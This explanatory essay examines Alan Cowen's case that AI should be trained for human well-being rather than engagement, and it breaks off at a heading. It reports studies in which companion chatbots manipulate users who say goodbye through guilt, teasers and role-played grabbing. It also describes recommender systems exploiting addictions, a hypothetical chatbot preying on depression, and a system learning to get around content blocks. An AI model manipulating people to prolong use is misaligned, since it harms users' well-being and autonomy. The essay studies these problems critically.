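# Alan Cowen's argument that AI should optimize for well-being, not engagement

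## Alan Cowen and the outline of his argument

Alan Cowen is an emotion scientist who co-founded Hume AI, a voice-AI company, and moved to Google DeepMind in January 2026. He argues that developers should train AI to improve people's well-being rather than to maximize engagement. Well-being is how well a person's life goes for them, including everyday emotion, satisfaction with life and health. Engagement is how much people use a product, as measured by time spent, clicks, replies or return visits. He thinks an AI trained to maximize engagement will learn to exploit people, much as social media feeds did.

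Cowen thinks expressive signals, such as laughs, sighs and a frustrated tone of voice, can help an AI learn whether it is doing its user good. His company's business was measuring such signals, so the remedy he recommends is close to the product he sold.

### Career

Cowen holds a PhD in psychology from the University of California, Berkeley, according to *A Devotion to Emotion*, NVIDIA's page for a podcast he appeared on. His research maps the emotions that people express in the face, the voice and language. Much of the earlier software for reading faces relied on six categories (anger, fear, happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise) that the psychologist Paul Ekman made standard. Cowen thinks six is far too few. In *Hume AI with Alan Cowen*, an April 2022 episode of the software podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots, he said that these categories capture only about 30 percent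 of what people perceive in an expression. By then, his own models distinguished 28 kinds of facial expression.

He joined Google part time as a graduate student and later worked there full time for a few years. *He Built an AI Model That Can Decode Your Emotions*, another podcast, credits him with helping to set up the company's research into affective computing, the study of software that recognizes and responds to emotion. In one project, his team trained an algorithm to label 16 facial expressions and ran it on videos from around the world, mostly home videos. The situations in which people made each expression were largely the same across regions. He also helped build GoEmotions, a dataset for recognizing emotion in text, and worked with Facebook and several startups.

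Cowen had meant to become a professor. In *Empathy in AI*, a 2023 interview, he told the podcast host Brett that the pandemic ended academic job searches for the year, so he stayed at Google longer than planned. He left in 2021, partly because he found it hard to get research from such a large company to the public.

### Hume AI and the Hume Initiative

Hume AI, founded in 2021, first sold a service that scored the expressions in videos, recordings, images and text sent by developers. Developers could then link those scores to other data, such as customers' own reports of satisfaction, and compare how people reacted to two versions of a product. By the time of the 2023 interview, the company had raised more than $17 million, and about 3,500 people had signed up for the service.

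Much of the early money went into data. Cowen complained that the people who label photographs for existing datasets respond to more than the expression. They tend to see people in sunglasses as proud, for instance, and an algorithm that learns from their labels will do the same. Hume AI therefore ran experiments in many countries in which participants saw or heard a random selection of emotionally strong images, videos or music, to weaken the link between who they were and what they were likely to feel.

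The company later built voice models that respond to expression as well as measure it. Its Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) is a speech-to-speech system that Hume AI still offers, according to the company's *Model Architecture* page. Cowen explained in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 843 transcript* (2025) that the company's model processes the sound of the user's speech along with the words and adjusts its own tone in reply.

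Alongside the company, Cowen set up a nonprofit, the Hume Initiative, to write ethical guidelines for what it calls empathic AI. Its *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* define the term as any technology explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion. Cowen thought most statements of AI ethics stopped at broad principles and left it unclear who would apply them. In its guidelines, the Initiative considers uses one by one, supporting some under stated conditions and rejecting others, including mass surveillance. The guidelines are based on a few general principles, set out in the Initiative's *Guiding Principles*, including one against treating human emotion as a means to an end. Hume AI's terms of use require customers to follow the guidelines.

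Cowen has called the committee that wrote them independent. The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* lists eleven people, including respected outside members such as the Berkeley psychologist Dacher Keltner, a privacy lawyer, a scholar of health law and a former research director of Affectiva, another emotion-AI company. But Cowen is also on the list, and in April 2022 he told Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots that Hume AI was the Initiative's sole supporter. He also said in that interview that a company that does not plan to do anything unethical loses nothing by committing itself publicly and gains customers who would otherwise be suspicious.

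### How he has stated the argument

Cowen has made his case mostly in talks and interviews, and its emphasis has changed with the technology. He gave an early version in a 2021 conference talk about how to get AI to do what people ask without harming them in the process. *Why Building AI with Empathy Matters* (Shein, 2021) reported on the talk that December. In a January 2022 Washington Post profile, headlined "Former Google scientist says the computers that run our lives exploit us", he directed the argument at social media. He imagined platforms that gauge a user's mood and adjust the feed to improve it, checking whether a post still made someone sad a day or two after it was gone.

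The Giant Robots interview followed in April 2022 and covered digital assistants and household robots as well as feeds. Cowen wrote in *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, an undated essay from the company's earlier years, that "the future of technology hinges on the measurement of human well-being." He gave this as the reason both the company and the nonprofit existed.

Cowen's tone became more urgent after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A few months later, he told Brett that the problem had become pressing sooner than he would have predicted, and that part of him hoped progress would stall and leave time to react. He returned to the subject in December 2023 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*, a long podcast interview that opens with how to define happiness and how AI could make people happy. The *Intelligent Machines* interview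 of October 2025 appears to be his latest full statement of the argument. By then his hosts were asking about people who confide in chatbots or fall in love with them.

### The move to Google DeepMind

On January 22, 2026, Hume AI (2026) announced that Google had licensed some of its technology, that Cowen had joined Google, and that Andrew Ettinger would become chief executive. The license is non-exclusive, so Hume AI can still sell the same technology to others. About seven senior engineers went to DeepMind with Cowen, according to HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026). PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*, citing Wired, reports that their task is to build voice and emotion technology into Google's most advanced models. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals* called the arrangement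 "a covert takeover with extra steps", though Hume AI remains a separate company.

In his comment in the announcement, Cowen praised Hume AI's data and training infrastructure as what AI laboratories need now that voice is becoming the main way to use AI. He did not mention well-being or engagement, so it is unclear whether his work at Google follows the aims he set out at Hume AI.

Ettinger came from Appen, a supplier of training data, and has taken Hume AI further into that business. The company expected more than $100 million in revenue for 2026 from research partnerships. It sells other laboratories voice data, evaluations and a "voice gym" for training their models. In July 2026 it published a benchmark, described in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), that compares more than 40 voice models and draws on over a million human ratings, according to Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*. The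 company still speaks of aligning AI with human well-being, but on its *About* page it now presents its products as a way to find out whether a voice model sounds natural, reliable, emotionally aware and appropriate. That is a much narrower test than whether people are better off for having talked to the model.

### Reward, proxy and RLHF

Cowen's argument is about what developers train their systems to aim for, and it needs three technical terms.

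A reward is the number that a developer trains a system to maximize. It works like the score in a video game for a player who has no manual. She tries things, keeps the moves that raise the score and drops the rest, and she can get very good without knowing what the designer intended. A system that recommends videos might earn a point for every minute watched.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something one cares about but cannot measure directly. Schools want pupils to understand a subject, so they set exams. Marks track understanding fairly well until pupils start to work for the marks alone, say by memorizing old exams. Minutes spent in an app are also a proxy for whether the app is worth anyone's time.

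In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and those predictions become the reward used to train the first model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. Cowen told Brett that the method had worked better than he would have expected, but he objected that one group of raters, judging answers in a narrow range of situations, cannot represent every user. He would supplement the raters' judgments with users' own reactions, such as their facial expressions.

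### The four premises

Taken together, Cowen's statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. An AI that is good at pursuing goals will find harmful ways to reach a narrow one.
2. Engagement is a narrow goal of this kind.
3. Developers can measure well-being well enough to train AI on it, partly through people's expressions.
4. An AI that put human well-being above its other goals would be aligned with human interests.

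Cowen's favorite illustration of the trouble with narrow goals is a capable household robot told to make the most delicious healthy meal it can from whatever is in the kitchen. The robot finds the cat there and cooks it, since it is lean meat. This meets every condition in the request, because the owner never thought to rule it out. Researchers call the general difficulty the alignment problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* explains it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that has the goal of making paperclips and eventually turns its human masters into them. Cowen distinguishes this problem, which can arise even when the developer has the best of intentions, from deliberate misuse, such as asking a chatbot how to build a bomb. He expects the danger to grow as AI gets smarter, and he doubts that blocking dangerous content will contain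 it, since a clever enough system can learn what triggers the block.

Cowen grants that an algorithm rewarded for engagement might increase it by making an app better. But it might also use clickbait, or keep people with addictions on the app longer by showing them what they are addicted to. If engagement is all that counts toward the reward, nothing in the training favors the first method over the others. He gave Brett a similar example in which an ad-funded service's chatbot learns that preying on a user's depression or low self-esteem keeps the conversation going. He does not hold that engagement is always a bad target. In April 2022 he called it "not necessarily a bad proxy" for what people want to spend time on, and that June, on Hume AI's own podcast, *The Feelings Lab* (2022), he said that technology companies do not simply maximize engagement at all costs. By October 2025 he was saying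 that optimizing for engagement would be an issue in most applications.

Cowen concedes that nobody can measure emotions directly, because they are internal states. But software can measure how people express them, and researchers can check those measurements against what people report about their feelings, mental health and satisfaction. Over the longer term, he would add indirect indicators such as educational outcomes, suicide rates and mortality. The variety matters because a well-being score based on only one or two signals would itself be a narrow goal, and the story of the robot and the cat would apply to it too.

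Cowen has stated the last premise in two forms, the first weaker than the second. In 2023 he wanted AI to have "an overriding interest in human well-being", so that it could set aside any objective it found to conflict with well-being. Under this version, a shop's AI assistant could still try to sell shoes, as long as it gave up the sale when the purchase would harm the customer. In 2025 he told TWiT that "there is no other purpose for AI reasoning other than human well-being". He drew this from David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher he named the company after. Hume wrote that reason is the slave of the passions, and Cowen takes this to mean that the only moral good is people's happiness or other positive emotion. He also said that people could in theory trust an AI built the right way more than they trust each other, because each person's own well-being competes with other people's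 and the AI would have no such competing interest.

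## Engagement as a training objective

Cowen's first two premises are that a capable AI will find harmful ways to reach a narrow goal, and that engagement is a narrow goal. His examples were feeds that serve clickbait or exploit addictions, and an ad-funded chatbot that exploits users' low self-esteem or depression. He told Brett that such a chatbot might encourage drug use if that raised engagement.

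### How a system could learn to exploit people

If a developer rewards a recommendation system for minutes of use, the system tries different selections of posts on many people, and training strengthens whatever tends to produce longer visits. A woman might stay ten minutes longer because she has found a good lecture, and a man with a gambling problem because the feed keeps showing him betting tips. Both visits add the same ten minutes to the reward, which doesn't reflect why either person stayed.

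The harm can occur without anyone intending it, since the developer may sincerely believe that more minutes of use are a sign of a good product and never learn how the algorithm produced some of them. Cowen told Brett that the algorithm "can find instrumental goals that get it there that are actually terrible" (an instrumental goal is a step toward the real one). He says social media companies, some of which he advised, discovered this while developing their recommendation algorithms.

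Cowen gave a milder example on the podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots. Someone taps a notification, and the app shows them an unrelated but provocative comment thread that draws them in. He said this is worse if the algorithm can detect that the person is in a bad mood, perhaps from a food order canceled late at night or the way they spoke to a digital assistant.

The example helps explain why he expects the danger to grow as systems become more capable. A crude system learns what keeps the average person scrolling, while a better one can learn what works on a particular person at a particular moment. It will also have more ways to act on what it learns once assistants and robots control devices in the home. But a more capable system is also more useful, and Cowen does not show that exploitation must grow faster than usefulness. One reason it might is that people need only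 so much help. Once a chatbot has fully answered a question, it has few honest ways to prolong the conversation.

### Evidence from social media

If Cowen is right about feeds, ranking posts for engagement should give people something different from what they say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Twitter, now X. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting behavior such as replying, retweeting or lingering.

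In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each one they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings normally vary). They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier. Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection a little better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so at least for political content, a system that increased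 engagement did not give people what they said they wanted.

This supports a limited form of the second premise. The researchers did not test clickbait or addiction, and a reaction to a single tweet is very different from a person's well-being over months. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps. The participants in Milli and colleagues' study were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

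They also tried re-ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. People may sincerely ask for a feed that confirms their views.

Engagement also covers several behaviors, and some are better proxies than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in the fall of 2024. It used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values participants said they held. The values in posts from accounts that participants followed correlated moderately with their own (0.30 on average), but the values that the algorithm amplified correlated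 negatively with their own (−0.15).

People's likes and reposts matched their values. Their replies matched much less well, and among Democrats slightly contradicted those values, possibly because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not shown that replies cause the mismatch between the feed and users' values, and in a replication the feed matched Republicans' values slightly. If their explanation is right, though, a platform could do much better by rewarding different kinds of engagement, without measuring well-being.

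### Evidence from companion chatbots

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of emotional support, respond when users say goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then announcing that it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times with each of six apps and judged whether the reply used emotional manipulation to prolong the conversation. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), some hinted at something interesting still to come, and some role-played grabbing the user's arm.

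| App | Carried ads | Sold premium add-ons | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did it.

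The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults talk with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and the chatbot answered with a randomly assigned reply. After a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed 98 seconds. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one.

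Curiosity and anger accounted for some of the extra engagement, but the researchers found no sign that enjoyment did. They read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and many people were just being polite. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" line worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, and again did not increase enjoyment.

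This is better evidence for the second premise than the Twitter audit, because engagement rose sharply with no sign that people benefited. The measured harm was small, about a minute of someone's time, but a companion app can repeat the tactic every day.

The first premise also requires that a system learned the tactic because engagement was its reward. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior came from optimization, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. A model trained on romantic fiction might generate pleas to stay even if it had never been rewarded for them. The experiments do show that a system rewarded for the number of messages after a goodbye could raise its score more than fourteenfold with one sentence.

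### Do companies maximize engagement?

Cowen has given different answers about whether technology companies put engagement above everything else. According to the summary in Hume AI's *Episode 23 Well-being*, he said in June 2022 that they do not simply maximize engagement at all costs. But in the essay recommending that episode, he wrote that the industry had traditionally embraced a business model that "prioritizes engagement at any cost".

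The evidence better supports the milder statement. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already survey users about individual posts, train models to predict the answers and use the predictions in ranking. This can even improve user retention. But platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so engagement still dominates ranking. A company that depends on advertising also has a reason to keep prioritizing engagement whenever satisfying users would reduce their time on the platform.

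Subscriptions should weaken the incentive to maximize engagement, but they may not remove it. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing from an extra hour of use, and it needs customers who think the product is worth renewing. But as De Freitas and colleagues point out, subscription companies also profit from keeping people attached. Among the six companion apps, Replika had no ads, yet it responded manipulatively more than twice as often as Chai, which had them, though six apps are too few to show whether subscriptions reduce manipulation.

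Fear of losing customers might still restrain them. The researchers showed each of 1,137 people one randomly assigned farewell, either neutral or manipulative, and asked whether they would stop using such an app. The average answer on a 100-point scale was 46 after the neutral farewell and 74 after the arm-grabbing reply. The "one more thing" line, which prolonged conversations most, did not raise the average, so a company that watched only its cancellations would have no reason to remove it.

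### Time spent and advertising in chatbots

OpenAI, the largest chatbot company, says it does not train ChatGPT to maximize time spent. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. People may want a social media app to fill an evening with videos, but they usually want an assistant to finish the job, so time spent is an especially poor proxy for an assistant's value.

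OpenAI says in the same post that it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. But return visits are also a form of engagement, and people return both to tools that help them and to tools they have grown dependent on. OpenAI concedes in the post that one of its models had sometimes failed to recognize emotional dependency.

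The ad-funded chatbot Cowen described was hypothetical in 2023. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers. It promised that ads would not influence answers and wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August. Its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

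EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system that picks the ads runs separately from the one that writes the replies. But a language model interprets the conversation to nominate ads, and most campaigns now use pay-per-click or bidding optimized for the advertiser's desired outcome. So a goal that serves someone other than the user already shapes how one AI system uses people's conversations, even if it doesn't affect the answers. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says its safeguards help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. That addresses part of Cowen's worry, which was mainly about what the chatbot itself would say.

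Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, argues in *Claude is a space to think* that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company an incentive to increase time spent and return visits, and that such incentives tend to expand once a product has them. Cowen's employer, Google DeepMind, may soon have the same incentive. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that it is hiring an engineering director to develop ads for its Gemini app that use context from several messages in a chat.

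Outsiders can't easily check whether a company trains its models the way it publicly promises. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that regulators require regular independent audits of AI advertising systems and strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and the teams that align models.

### Emotional Primacy

The Hume Initiative has a rule against treating human emotion as a means to an end, which it calls the Principle of Emotional Primacy. It lists purchases, engagement and habit formation among third-party objectives. The Initiative is concerned that an AI given both emotional cues and one of these objectives can learn which emotions to provoke.

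A voice assistant that sells insurance might be rewarded for each sale. If it can detect anxiety in a caller's voice, it may learn that anxious callers buy more, and then that certain remarks make callers anxious. It may then use those remarks to sell more insurance. Under Cowen's principle, developers may still build a system that makes people laugh more or get angry less, but they must choose that effect deliberately, guided by measures of well-being, and not let the algorithm discover it as a way to sell something.

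The Initiative also lists uses it will not support. According to AOL's 2024 press report *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*, these include "optimising for user engagement", as an example of manipulation and deception. This is stricter than Cowen's remark that engagement is not necessarily a bad proxy. The stricter rule makes sense for a system that can detect loneliness in someone's voice, because it has more to exploit than a system that records only clicks.

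However, the rule covers only technology explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion. A feed that ranks posts by predicted replies falls outside it, even if the feed has in effect learned to make people angry. Cowen has written that neural networks with enough data already learn on their own to recognize emotional behavior, and that people have little insight into what they learn. The feeds that first prompted his argument could therefore continue unchanged without breaking the Initiative's rules.

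### Enforcement

Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* require customers to follow the guidelines, and Cowen told AOL that developers could deploy only uses on the supported list. But the document names no outside inspector and no penalty. The company has to enforce the guidelines itself, which would mean turning away paying customers, and while Cowen ran it he also sat on the body that wrote them. A customer could describe its product as a wellness companion and still judge its success by session length.

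Hume AI's early product made this a practical problem. Cowen told Brett that its tools could map measurements of expression to whatever metrics a client already tracked in its application. If the client supplied customers' reports of satisfaction, the model would learn which expressions accompany satisfaction. A client could instead supply sales or minutes of use, and the model would learn which expressions come before a purchase or a long session. The client could then train a chatbot to produce them. The software would work equally well for either purpose, so the safeguard was the contract and Hume AI's willingness to enforce it.

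## Well-being and how it could be measured

Cowen assumes in his third premise that developers can train AI on well-being. To do this, they need a definition of well-being and measures that rise and fall with it.

### What counts as well-being

Cowen told The Cognitive Revolution that happiness is the experience of positive emotions in the moment. Well-being also includes satisfaction with life, which is how people judge those experiences when they look back. The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* defines well-being more broadly as "the experience of living a good life", with comfort, health, happiness, fulfillment and as much emotional variety as the person wants.

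Emotional variety matters because people sometimes want to feel bad. People often watch horror films to be frightened, and a device that cheered up a mourner during a funeral would not obviously help him. The Initiative uses both cases to warn developers against simply minimizing negative emotions. It wants AI to increase positive emotions on balance without narrowing the range of emotions people feel.

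The Initiative treats user satisfaction with a product as only an indirect measure of well-being, and gives tobacco as its reason. Smokers may die of lung cancer even though they liked their cigarettes and recommended the brand to friends.

Cowen is less careful about preferences. In *He Built an AI Model That Can Decode Your Emotions*, he said that a person's preference is "whatever is going to make you happier", or more amused or awed. But people often want things that they don't expect to make them happier. A woman may want to know whether she carries the gene for an incurable disease, even though she expects the answer to frighten her. Cowen's own fourth premise assumes that an AI will sometimes have to choose between doing what its user wants and doing what is good for them. It would never have to if preferences and happiness always coincided.

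### The Initiative's three tiers

The Initiative thinks that no measure of well-being is perfect but that many are good enough. It sorts them into three tiers, each with self-reports and what it calls objective proxies.

| Tier | Self-reports | Objective proxies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Day to day | Present emotions, mental health questionnaires | Expressive behavior, harmful behavior such as self-harm or substance abuse |
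| 2. Longer term | Past emotions, satisfaction with life, altruism | Physical health, progress toward goals, job loss or imprisonment, accurate beliefs |
| 3. Less direct | Satisfaction with the product, repeated informed consent | Bodily signs of emotion, such as sweating or heart rate |

Expressive behavior is in the first tier. Software can record it often without interrupting anyone. People are also less likely to adjust a laugh than a questionnaire answer to look good or please a researcher. But the meaning of an expression depends on the setting. A triumphant shout is normal on a football field and odd in a comedy club, so a developer who only counted positive and negative expressions would misread many of them. The Initiative therefore advises developers to check expressions against occasional self-reports.

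It also recommends that developers use several measures together, especially in risky applications, and make sure they don't improve one by worsening another. How much they should monitor depends on the risk and the number of users. Any service that people use for over an hour a day on average counts as high-risk, and the strictest standard applies to high-risk services with more than a million daily users. Under this standard, developers should track at least four measures every day in at least 10,000 randomly chosen users and make anonymized results public. At least two of the measures must come from Tier 1 and another from Tier 1 or 2.

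A companion app could meet even this standard without ever asking users whether they were satisfied with their lives. Its four measures could be expressions, present emotions and harmful behavior, which are all in Tier 1, and satisfaction with the product. The Initiative recommends measuring emotions days or weeks after use where possible, but its thresholds do not require that.

Tracking well-being does not show what caused it. If an app's users are happier than other people, the app may have helped them, or happy people may have been more likely to download it. The Initiative asks developers to run experiments before release, such as A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compares the results.

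### How Hume AI measures expressions

Cowen calls his approach to emotion semantic space theory. He collects large numbers of judgments about expressions, using dozens of emotion words, and then works out statistically how many separate dimensions are needed to account for those judgments. Ekman, by contrast, started from six basic emotions, and other psychologists start from two scales, one for how pleasant a feeling is and one for how much energy it carries.

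These dimensions are continuous, so an expression can lie between familiar emotions. Schadenfreude, for example, does not need its own label because raters who see it choose both amusement and contempt. Cowen told The Cognitive Revolution that emotion words also carry more information than sliders, such as one running from unpleasant to pleasant. The words that raters chose predicted almost all the explainable variation in slider ratings, while the sliders predicted only about 20 percent of the variation in the words.

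If the women in a model's training videos are mostly in situations that call for polite smiles, the model may learn to read politeness into women's faces. Hume AI assigns tasks at random in its experiments partly to prevent this.

*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used imitation for the same purpose. The team, which included Cowen and others at Hume AI, asked 5,833 people in six countries to copy the expressions in 4,659 photographs. This produced 423,193 images, with many faces making each expression. Participants also rated the expressions, in their own languages, on 48 emotions and mental states. The team then trained a neural network to predict the ratings without relying on the person's appearance or surroundings, and found 28 distinct dimensions.

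People in different cultures may agree on what an expression means and still use it differently. Cowen said that broad, excited smiles are less common in East Asia and Britain than in the United States, and that customer service calls sound quite different from one country to another. A company that compared its users' well-being by counting smiles would therefore tend to overestimate how well Americans are doing. Cowen's solution is to train a separate model for each culture on the outcome of interest.

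### Do expressions reveal feelings?

The best-known evidence that expressions have consistent meanings comes from a study of 16 facial expressions that Cowen led while at Google. The researchers analyzed about 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries (Technology Networks, *The 16 Facial Expressions Most Commonly Shared Around the World*) to see which expressions tended to appear in which contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) reports that each expression had its own pattern of contexts and that these patterns were 70 percent preserved across 12 regions of the world.

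The study's scale is impressive, and the clips show how people behave outside the laboratory. But the study connects expressions with situations, and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. A wedding guest may smile out of joy or because someone is pointing a camera at her.

In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University and four other scientists published a review of more than 1,000 papers on whether faces reveal emotions. They concluded that it is "not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile" or anger from a scowl, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Barrett told The Times, in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), that people scowl only about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability,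 not stereotypical expressions*, researchers analyzed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that the actors portrayed only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) with at least moderate consistency.

The Nature study and the review are compatible. Smiles can be more common at happy events worldwide even if a single smile is weak evidence of how one person feels. Weak evidence may be enough for an A/B test with thousands of users, since individual misreadings tend to cancel out in an average. They won't cancel out if one version of the product changes how people express themselves without changing how they feel, as a chattier voice assistant might if it drew more polite laughter.

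Cowen responds to this kind of criticism by saying that his models measure expressions, not feelings. He told AOL that Hume AI aimed only to understand people's overt expressions. Its software labels a face with the word people would choose if they saw the expression on its own, and he accepts that the label may be wrong in context.

The models can also misclassify overt expressions. AOL's reporter said "I love you" to Hume AI's voice interface as hatefully as he could, and it scored him 1 out of 1 for love. Cowen replied that the model had probably never encountered those words in that tone.

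Cowen's answer addresses Barrett's main complaint, which was about companies that claim to detect emotions, but it leaves a gap in his own argument. A developer can use expressions to measure well-being only if the expressions are some evidence of how people feel, and those feelings are some evidence of how people's lives are going.

Some evidence links expressions to feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyzed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Cowen also says that his models are much better at predicting whether a person is experiencing depression when they use tone of voice and other nonverbal signals as well as the person's words. The link from momentary feelings to a good life is harder to establish, because it requires studies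 that follow people over time.

### Chatbots' effects over several weeks

Researchers have begun to run such studies on chatbots, though mostly with questionnaires. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice versions of the chatbot and to different kinds of conversation.

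The assigned condition had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. This fits Cowen's view that engagement is a poor proxy for well-being, but lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been better off without it.

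In a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score and measured it before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later.

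About 75 percent of the people who received personal advice said at the follow-up that they had acted on it. Just after the conversation, the advice group's well-being had changed slightly less favorably than that of people who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who acted on the chatbot's suggestions reported greater gains in well-being, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Perhaps motivated people are more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

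As in the OpenAI and MIT trial, everyone talked to a chatbot, so the results do not show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one. They also cover only one short conversation, with a filter that removed potentially harmful replies. But they illustrate why the Initiative asks for experiments. A company that surveyed only the people who took its chatbot's advice would have found them feeling better and might have credited the advice.

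A later French trial did include a control group that carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group did. Yet compared with the control group, they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, had more symptoms of depression and ate more meals alone.

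This is the strongest evidence here for separating well-being from momentary happiness. It is also a problem for measuring well-being through expressive signals. People presumably smile more and sound warmer in conversations they enjoy, so a developer who judged the chatbots by users' expressions during the chats might have concluded that the month had improved their well-being.

Chatbots need not have this effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that Flourish, the wellness app that never tried to manipulate users who said goodbye, had positive effects on the well-being of American college students in a six-week randomized trial. Its chatbot holds brief conversations and then steers students toward short exercises based on research into well-being. The students and the comparison differed from those in the French trial, so the app's design may not explain all of the difference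 in results. Still, the finding gives some support to Cowen's belief that developers can build AI that improves people's lives and measure whether they have succeeded.

### European limits on emotion recognition

Cowen argued in his October 2025 interview that blanket bans on emotion recognition could backfire by preventing researchers from finding out whether AI is helping or harming its users, according to TWiT's *The Ethics of AI That Reads Your Emotions*.

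The European Union's AI Act, as AOL described it after its approval in May 2024, prohibits emotion recognition only in certain settings, including workplaces and schools. It also distinguishes between identifying an expression, which it allows, and inferring the person's emotional state from it. Andrew McStay, who directs the Emotional AI Lab at Bangor University, pointed out that this leaves a loophole. A call center could arguably discipline an employee because software classified her voice as grumpy, as long as nobody inferred that she was grumpy.

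If Cowen's models measure only expressions, as he claims, they would be on the permitted side of that line. Using them to measure well-being could fall under the ban, since it requires inferring how people feel. His objection therefore has some force for a school that wants to know whether an AI tutor is making its pupils miserable, though the school could ask the pupils. The British and French trials detected changes in well-being without software that reads emotions. The ban, as AOL described it, also would not stop a company from studying adults who use its chatbot at home.

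### Should well-being override what the user wants?

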